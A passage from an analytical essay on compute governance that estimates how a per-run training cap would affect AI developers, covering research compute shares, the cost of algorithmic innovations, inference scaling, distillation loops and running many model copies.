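Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending, so for them to account for half of the operations, their chips would have to do about 9.4 times (90.4 ÷ 9.6) as much arithmetic per dollar as the rest. The corresponding ratio is about 7 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax. The ratios for OpenAI and Z.ai seem unlikely as averages over a whole research programme, but MiniMax's doesn't seem out of the question, particularly if its other work includes a lot of inference, where utilisation is low. The claim that most research operations happen outside final runs is therefore fairly safe for OpenAI in 2024 and less so for MiniMax.

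The share of spending may be the better measure for the argument about large holdings. A chip held idle for the next experiment is still unavailable for other work, and a company with more chips can leave more of them idle.

### Research and customers

These percentages exclude the chips that serve customers. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 against the $5 billion on research, so research took nearly three quarters of the total. In 2025 the split was roughly even, but research spending still rose to about $8 billion because total spending more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 900,000 H100-equivalents available for research at the end of that year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether final runs still took about a tenth of research compute, but if they did, some 800,000 were available for experiments, generating data and other research work.

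*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and estimates, based on the filing, that less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, a faster rate than OpenAI's in 2025. These figures do not separate final runs from experiments, so they do not add to the three shares above.

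Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI developers regularly report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI systems carry out, and how well people oversee those systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic's breakdown for the week of 13 to 20 July shows that about 12% of the compute for AI research and development went to work driven by AI, and about 6% to safety.

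These are the company's own estimates for a single week, and a week in which a big training run starts or ends could look different. The two categories may overlap, since AI systems can also do safety research. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor guide to the total effort. The 12% is more relevant to a run cap, because it suggests that AI systems working as researchers already take about as large a share of research compute at Anthropic as final training runs took at OpenAI in 2024, though the companies and years differ and the categories may overlap. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited public disclosure.

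The need to serve customers also limits how many chips a company can shift into research. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs reached 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that stopped serving customers to run more experiments would soon have trouble paying for its compute, unless investors or a parent company covered the bill. Google and Meta have other large businesses to draw on, so what limits them is how much the chips could earn in other uses.

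### How much a run cap would reach

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $480 million, or 7% of its $6.8 billion compute bill, on final training runs. A per-run cap would have directly governed roughly that share of its computing. At the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, GPT-4.5's estimated chips and training time correspond to between 1 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed that run, while a cap of 10^25 would have forced OpenAI to replace it, at $390 million, with one costing about $22 million.

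That would have freed nearly $370 million for other research, adding only about 8% to the $4.5 billion that OpenAI was already spending outside final runs. Most of the spare compute that worries critics of run caps exists even without a cap, because companies already choose to use it for things other than final runs.

The 7% figure somewhat understates how much spending a cap would affect. Spending outside final runs includes training models that are never released, and a cap would cover those runs too. It also includes generating training data, which counts towards the finished model under the EU's method. Some experiments are also large, because developers want to test an idea close to full size before committing to it.

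A bigger uncertainty is whether companies would keep spending so much on experiments if they could not follow them with a large run. In many experiments, developers train a series of small models to find settings that will work for a much larger one. An error in a $390 million run is expensive enough to justify many such experiments. If an experiment found a way to do the same training with 10% less compute, it would save $39 million on a $390 million run but only about $2 million on a $22 million run. An experiment that cost $10 million would therefore pay for itself in a single $390 million run, but the company would have to use the improvement in at least five $22 million runs to recover the cost.

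Companies also have reasons to look for better methods besides saving money on training. If a cap stops every company from training a larger model, better methods become the main way to train a more capable one, and even an expensive improvement could be worth having if it puts a company ahead of its rivals. An improvement that makes a model cheaper to run also saves money every time a customer uses it, whatever the size of the training run. So a cap would probably make rehearsals for very large runs less valuable and some other experiments more valuable. We can't tell from current spending shares which effect would be larger, because companies chose them without a cap.

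The closest thing to a test came at OpenAI after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. New methods for training models to reason had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Learning to use those methods took many experiments, and projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion while the final training run got smaller.

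In this case, at least, a smaller final run did not make experiments less worthwhile. But OpenAI faced no legal limit. It was short of time and under pressure from competitors, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger runs once it knew how to scale the new methods. Some of the experiments may have been preparation for those later runs, and a company that expected a cap to last would have had less reason to do those experiments.

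## What experiments can achieve when every run is capped

Under a cap, companies would rely on better methods, which can involve the design of the network, the choice of training text, or the settings that control training. Researchers find most of these methods by trial and error. The value of spare chips therefore depends on how big a trial must be to be informative and how many trials it takes to find something useful.

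### Comparing methods

In the simplest experiment, researchers train two small models that differ in only one way, such as how they encode word order, and compare their prediction error, or loss, on text neither has seen. A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into compute. If the old method needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 3 × 10^18, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2.

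*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain for a series of well-known changes to language models. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as the standard design from before 2017, but when the team made all the changes at once, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Some of the changes presumably solve the same problem. Researchers therefore have to test combinations too, and ten changes that can each be included or left out give 1,024 combinations.

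Each method also needs its own settings. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older way of adjusting a model's parameters, was much worse for this kind of model than the newer Adam. Later work found that the gap nearly disappears with the right settings. A fair comparison therefore requires a sweep, a series of runs that tries a range of settings for each method.

### One sweep, step by step

The best-known sweep is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of 10^21 FLOP can train a model of 1 billion parameters on about 167 billion tokens, or a model of 5 billion on about 33 billion. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between.

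To find the best model size for a given compute budget, DeepMind's researchers trained models of different sizes with the same compute and plotted each model's loss against its size. The points form a shallow U. As *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) explains, the usual procedure is to fit a parabola to the points and take its minimum as the best size for that budget. DeepMind did this for nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. When the nine best sizes are plotted against compute on axes marked in powers of ten, they lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives the best size for a run that nobody has tried. DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for a model ten times as big and ten times as much text.

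DeepMind then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The model outperformed a much bigger one that had used about the same compute. The sweep took more than 400 training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that they used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or around 2.6 × 10^20 per run on average. The total is less than a fifth of the final model's compute, and about a hundredth of a single run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

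Sweeps can also mislead. An earlier one at OpenAI recommended spending more of any extra compute on model size and less on training text. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error partly to the study's small models. The two rules work about equally well in the range OpenAI tested, and the mistake wastes a lot of compute only in much larger runs. They estimate that by 2023 using the better rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

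Predictions have since become very accurate, at least for a fixed method. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of openly released models with training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Before the largest run finished, the developers published a forecast of its final loss based on the smaller runs. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run.

### What 36 innovations cost to discover

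Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to measure how much compute such discoveries take. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the original paper, including the comparison runs. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware where the paper disclosed it.

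| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | the network design behind most current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention (2022) | makes a central step of the transformer faster | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | balance model size against training text | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP |
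| ZeRO (2019) | spreads a large model's memory over many chips | negligible |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under various limits. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, mostly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its answer, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine do need a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training over many chips used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s. That kind of innovation would probably matter less under a strict cap, since a run of 10^25 FLOP doesn't need an enormous cluster.

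The limits in this exercise are much tighter than a per-run cap. Barnett compared each limit with all the compute in a paper, whereas a per-run cap would apply to each run separately. Multi-token prediction, the entry with the most compute, used less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments. Neither a per-run cap of 10^25 FLOP nor the 10^24 cap that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would have blocked any of the 36 entries.

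The whole catalogue adds up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of one run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP. At the utilisation assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s could do that much computing in five days.

That comparison understates the small owner's disadvantage, because the catalogue leaves out failed ideas, unpublished preliminary trials, the earlier research each innovation built on, and most of the later work that confirmed it in larger models. It also leaves out post-training and whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. If, purely for illustration, all this came to a hundred times the published compute, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take the owner of ten thousand chips 16 months and the owner of a million chips five days.

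Some of the omitted factors would lower the estimate of how much compute the discoveries required. Researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to economise, and under a limit they could run smaller trials and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The published figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute the researchers used, but the discoveries may have required less than those figures.

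The compute needed to develop an innovation is also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year, but the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips explain only part of the trend. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s in 2028, and 10^25 FLOP around the middle of 2030. A per-run cap might not block even a 10^25 FLOP project, since the total covers many runs, but an owner of ten thousand chips could complete only about ten such projects a year.

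### What more compute buys

If good ideas take little compute to find, progress will continue under a run cap, and it won't be limited to the largest chip owners. A university group with eight H100s could have found half of the innovations in the catalogue, but universities produced only seven of the 36, and companies produced the other 29. Developers tend to cite their own work, which exaggerates the companies' share. DeepSeek, for example, developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model. Companies also employ many of the best researchers, so it's unclear from the count how much of their success came from compute.

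Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute are unlikely to out-innovate them. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had far more compute than most companies. But scarcity has one advantage, which is that it gives a company a strong reason to gamble on an unusual design that might save a lot of compute. A leader about to start an enormous run tends to stay with a recipe it trusts, because a failure would be so expensive.

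With more chips, a developer can try more ideas and better confirm which ones work. Confirmation matters because small trials are not always reliable. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small models and fail in large ones. Small trials can also make good ideas look bad. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, and became valuable only once models were much more capable.

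If small trials ranked ideas correctly, an owner of ten thousand chips could do nearly as well as an owner of a million, because it could screen many ideas with little compute and save its few large runs for the best ones. The advantage of large holdings therefore depends a lot on how often the ranking changes as runs get larger.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help models of any size by a similar factor, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones, or even harm them. They argue that the transformer and the mixture of experts are both compute-dependent. They tested several innovations by training small open-source language models at two sizes. The compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to a factor of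 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

That pattern would mislead researchers relying on a small trial, although these models were too small to show the expected gain. For evidence of that gain, Sanderson and colleagues rely on published comparisons, such as one in which a mixture of experts trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with similar compute requirements.

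Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers largely replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two trends to the training compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

Their reconstruction puts progress from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 3,360 for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Their product is about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Nearly everything else they tested gave a similar gain at every training size. At 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period might amount to a factor of only 20.

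The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to around 100,000 times more compute. Epoch AI made this objection to an earlier version of the paper, and noted that the experiments left out post-training and did not test better data. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller than they measured, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain, but the total changed.

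These results make a run cap look more effective than the catalogue does. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on scaling would make scale-dependent ideas harder to discover and to benefit from. But the effect depends on where the cap is set. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is nearly 800 times the run size in their 2023 estimate, so a capped company would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that size. It would lose further gains that appear only above 10^25 FLOP and have no legal way to find out which ideas produce them.

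Small experiments would not necessarily have missed the big discoveries. The transformer was already several times better than the LSTM in tiny models, so a small experiment would have shown that it was better but underestimated by how much. A small study could more plausibly have missed the Chinchilla rule. There may be other improvements that nobody has found because they make small models worse.

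### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. It used data on hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its main statistical model assumes that an improvement helps equally at every size, because the data showed little sign that the benefit varied with size.

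Estimates for recent years vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on the most compute-efficient models to reach each level of ability from 2023 to 2025. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a factor of about 10 a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

At the low end, entrants in a public contest train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach uses the contest's records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* to estimate progress of about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026 for models of that size, with the training data held constant.

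For each rate, the last column of this table gives the compute that today's methods would need to match a run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP three years from now, if that rate continued.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Equivalent of a 10^25 run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | small models of fixed size | 1.6 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training from 2012 to 2023, with growing runs | 2.1 | 9 × 10^25 |
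| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pre-training from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10 | 10^28 |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 4 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |

The annual gains are estimates, and the last column is an illustration. All the rates were estimated without a cap, and the higher ones would probably be lower with one. Companies often catch up through distillation, which lets them reach an existing ability with fewer resources but doesn't by itself produce a model more capable than the best teacher. Distillation would therefore help less if nobody could train a larger model, although a company could still use several specialised teachers or let one model work longer on its answers.

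Larger training runs can also make it look as if a company has found new methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that trains the same modern design with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with size, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A cap on each run would immediately end this apparent progress.

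Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the problem into two simple formulas. Let *A* be the quality of the methods, *T* the compute used for training and *C* the model's capability. The usual assumption is

*C* = *A* × *T*,

so better methods help without limit even when *T* is fixed. At the other extreme,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min means the smaller of the two. Here better methods help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until someone trains with more compute, and further experiments are useless.

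The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a permanent cap would work that way. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If they expected the cap to last, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has measured how well the best-funded laboratories would do at finding such methods.

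The uncertainty affects how often a regulator would have to revise the cap. At 1.6-fold a year, the regulator could review it every few years. At 10-fold, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to 10^24 within a year to hold capability constant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 and concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

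### Testing ideas at full size

A cap also changes which experiments a large owner can run. Without one, companies keep increasing the size of their biggest run, so it continues to use a substantial share of their compute. They can do few other runs near that size, so they have to test ideas in smaller models and extrapolate. With a cap, the maximum run size stays fixed as their holdings grow, so they can do more experiments at or near that size.

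For illustration, we can compare an owner that has 10^28 FLOP a year for research with a rival that has a hundredth as much. The larger figure is about what the 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI may have had for research at the end of 2025 could deliver in a year at 35% utilisation.

| | Largest run 10^27 FLOP | Largest run 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size runs the large owner can afford in a year | 10 | 1,000 |
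| Full-size tests if half its compute goes to them | 5 | 500 |
| Share of its year's compute that one failed test wastes | 10% | 0.1% |
| Full-size runs the rival can afford in a year | a tenth of one | 10 |

If its largest run is 10^27 FLOP, the owner can try five ideas a year at full size and has to judge the rest from smaller models. If its largest run is 10^25 FLOP, it can try 500 ideas a year in models of the size it will release, so it doesn't have to predict whether an idea that works at 10^22 FLOP will also work at 10^25. It can also test combinations of ideas, which is useful because the gains from separate ideas multiply poorly.

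The gap between the capped and uncapped cases would widen over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If an uncapped owner's compute grew 3.3-fold a year and its largest run grew 4.5-fold, the number of full-size runs it could do would fall from ten to about five in two years. Under a fixed cap, the same growth in chips would raise the number of full-size runs from 1,000 to nearly 11,000.

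The cap also removes the largest companies' reason for caution. A company that risks a tenth of its annual compute on one run will want a proven recipe, but if a failure wastes only a thousandth, it can try very strange designs. A failed full-size test would still waste a tenth of the smaller rival's annual compute. Smaller companies now benefit from being more willing to gamble, and under a cap that advantage could pass to the largest ones.

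The rival also gains in absolute terms. It did not have enough compute for even one run of 10^27 FLOP, and now it can do ten runs at the cap. Suppose both companies have the same thousand ideas. The rival could screen all of them at 10^22 FLOP each for a tenth of its annual compute, keep another tenth for its final model, and test the eight most promising ideas at the cap. The larger owner could skip the screening and test nearly all of the thousand at the cap. The rival's eight will include most of the valuable ideas if the screening is reliable, but it will miss the best ones if they look mediocre at 10^22 FLOP.

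Better forecasting would therefore reduce the advantage. Marin forecast its largest run using a three-hundredth of that run's compute. If every idea could be judged with the same fraction, the rival could assess about 2,700 ideas a year for a model of 10^25 FLOP and still train its final model. But Marin predicted how one known recipe would behave with more compute. It is much less certain that forecasts would work as well for an unfamiliar design, or for skills that emerge from reinforcement learning. A small error can also hide a real difference, since loss falls slowly with compute and many useful improvements are worth only a few per cent.

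The training contest gives some idea of research under a fixed size limit. Contestants have found many improvements, and most of those tested in a model about twelve times as large also worked. The gains were slightly bigger in the small model, though, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. A trick that works at only one size is of little use to a company that expects its next model to be ten times larger. Under a permanent cap, the company could use that trick in every model it trained, and the chip owner with the most full-size runs would have the best chance of finding it.

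However, five hundred full-size tests are of little use without enough good ideas, and the easy ones may run out. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up training in the same contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors' improvements cost more at the start, roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

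## What large-scale inference adds under a cap

A per-run training cap does not limit inference, such as running the AI agents in METR's experiment, unless it comes with a separate limit on running speed, as Aguirre's does. A company with spare chips can use them to let a model work longer on each question, to generate training material for the next model, or to run many copies at once, including copies that do AI research.

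### More computation per question

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A company can also have the model try many times and keep an attempt that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. Both methods improve the answers without changing the model's parameters, so inference can partly replace training.

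In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far extra inference can substitute for pre-training. As Ord summarises their work, ten times as much inference improved performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and the gains often levelled off after inference had grown by a few orders of magnitude. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times more inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. If that were generally true, a cap would constrain anyone with enough chips fairly little. But the estimate predates today's reasoning models, which companies train specifically to use long chains of reasoning well.

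Newer evidence comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written in August during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. The paper used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and data from Artificial Analysis, a company that gives many models the same tests and records how many tokens each one writes. The main comparison used four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by both training compute (in bands that each span about a factor of three) and the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

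Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 25-fold increase (1.4 orders of magnitude) in inference compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, but both ratios fall within the range of the 2023 estimate.

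Counting tokens probably overstates the compute needed to replace training with inference, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations. These figures are only illustrative, because real models often depart from the rule.

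The study relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so better methods may explain part of their lead. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, avoids both problems reasonably well. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on a test in which the model acts as a customer-service agent.

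If all companies trained to the same cap with similar methods, their models would have roughly the same ceiling on each task. More inference would bring a company's models closer to that ceiling but wouldn't raise it. So how much of an advantage would a large stock of chips be?

That depends on how many tokens a chip can produce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents could do about 10^25 FLOP of inference a day, which is about 2 × 10^19 per chip. Take a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, which just uses up a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token, so

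2 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 10^8 tokens per chip per day.

Ten thousand chips could then generate a trillion tokens a day, and a million chips could generate 100 trillion. Suppose answers to a hard question stop improving after 10 million tokens. The smaller owner could still answer 100,000 such questions a day, and could do as well on each one as its larger rival, whose advantage would be the number of questions it could answer.

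A large owner gains more where the ceiling is very high, mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord expects mathematics and programming to benefit most for this reason. If a model solves a problem once in 10 million attempts, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the first success takes a trillion tokens on average. Ten thousand chips would generate that many tokens in a day, and a million chips would take 14 minutes. Ruiloba Portilla's study does not cover this kind of repeated sampling, so its ceilings may be too low for such problems. More attempts do not help, however, if the model has no real chance of solving the problem.

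Better methods can also increase the number of tokens a model can use before its scores peak, without a larger training run. That number has generally grown over time, according to Ruiloba Portilla, although the gain per token shows no steady trend. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

### Inference that feeds the next model

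Long reasoning uses extra compute every time someone asks a question. A company can avoid repeating that computation by training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and can then let the new model reason at length to reach better ones. Ord describes how repeating these two steps produced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero started with a random network. To choose a move, the program called the network thousands of times while searching through possible continuations, and this search chose much better moves than the network alone. After playing 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

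Within 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, against 3,739 for that earlier version. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional.

It's much less clear that the same loop would take language models as far, because most questions lack the automatic check that Go's fixed rules and definite winner provide. Ord warned in October 2025 that the process might level off after a few rounds, and said that no laboratory had yet shown it working for language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a loop in public data either, but found conditions increasingly favourable to it. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes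 them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain, and averaging the data differently, without one extreme case, gives 27-fold.

A cap would limit this use of inference only if it counts the compute used to generate training text, which the EU's method does and California's wording does not. The difference could be very large. For the same 100-billion-parameter model, training on a token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP. If another model of that size writes the text and the company keeps one attempt in a hundred, generating each kept token takes another 2 × 10^13 FLOP. Under the EU's method, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow training on about 490 billion such tokens. If the compute for generating them didn't count, the same cap would allow about 17 trillion.

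Even under the EU's method, a company could keep repeating the loop if it trained a new model from scratch each round, because the method leaves a teacher's own training out of its student's total. Suppose each new model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its predecessor uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to write the training text. Every model in the series then has a total of 10^25 FLOP, however many came before it. A cumulative rule would add up all the rounds for AlphaGo Zero, which kept training the same network.

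At the utilisation assumed earlier for training, which is high for generating text, ten thousand H100s could complete about 11 of these generations in a year. A million H100s would supply enough compute for about 1,100, but the generations couldn't all run one after another because people need time to prepare and test each model. The larger owner could instead train dozens of versions of each generation and continue from the best one. This would be a substantial advantage if later generations kept improving, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they would.

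Ord points out that the EU's threshold brings oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could go through several rounds internally first, and outsiders might not notice. A cap would have to apply to internal models as well.

### Many copies at once

To compare the output of many copies of a model with human work, Epoch AI used METR's tests of GPT-5 on software tasks that take people a known amount of time. The model typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million per eight-hour day. The table combines that range with 10^8 tokens per chip per day and an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second per copy.

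| | 10,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Copies running at once | about 120,000 | about 12 million |
| Human workdays of output per day | 125,000 to 1.25 million | 12.5 million to 125 million |
| The same, with 100 times as much reasoning per task | 1,250 to 12,500 | 125,000 to 1.25 million |

These figures are all illustrative and apply only to tasks the model can already do. The last row follows Ord's observation that a model which needs a hundred times as much inference per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. An owner therefore has to choose between doing more tasks and spending more inference on each one.

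The absolute numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A model that followed the Chinchilla rule would have about 290 billion parameters at this cap, so the same chips would run only a third as many copies. Memory also matters, because a chip that handles long documents spends much of its time moving data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP per second suggests, so H100-equivalents may understate what newer chips can do.

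*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) avoids some of these problems by starting from the supply of high-speed memory, which limits chip production. It estimates how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, the result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents worldwide. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

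Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. Even the smaller owner in the table, with 10,000 chips, could in principle run enough copies to supply many times more workdays than all of those people. But the copies also need chips for their experiments. If each owner gave half its chips to AI researchers and half to experiments, the smaller would have 5,000 chips for experiments and the larger 500,000. The smaller owner could easily have far more AI researchers than it had chips to run experiments for.

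Without a cap, extra chips bring a double benefit, because their owner can run more copies and also train a better model for all of them to use. In an analysis of how AI might affect economic growth, Epoch AI expresses this as

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*,

where *I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute, and *c* is the exchange rate: saving a factor of ten in training costs *c* factors of ten in inference. Epoch AI takes *c* to be around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then produces four times the output, since there are twice as many copies and each gets twice as much done per unit of compute.

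With *c* equal to 1, an owner with a hundred times as many chips would produce 10,000 times the output. A cap that binds both owners makes *T* the same for each, so the ratio falls to 100. In this model, a run cap removes the increasing returns and leaves an advantage proportional to chips, which counts against the idea that a cap makes large holdings more powerful than they already are. The 10,000 is probably too high, because the exchange rate holds only over a few factors of ten. The 100 may also be too high when the output is research, because the formula assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, and researchers often duplicate one another's ideas.

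### What companies use internally

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million a person, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

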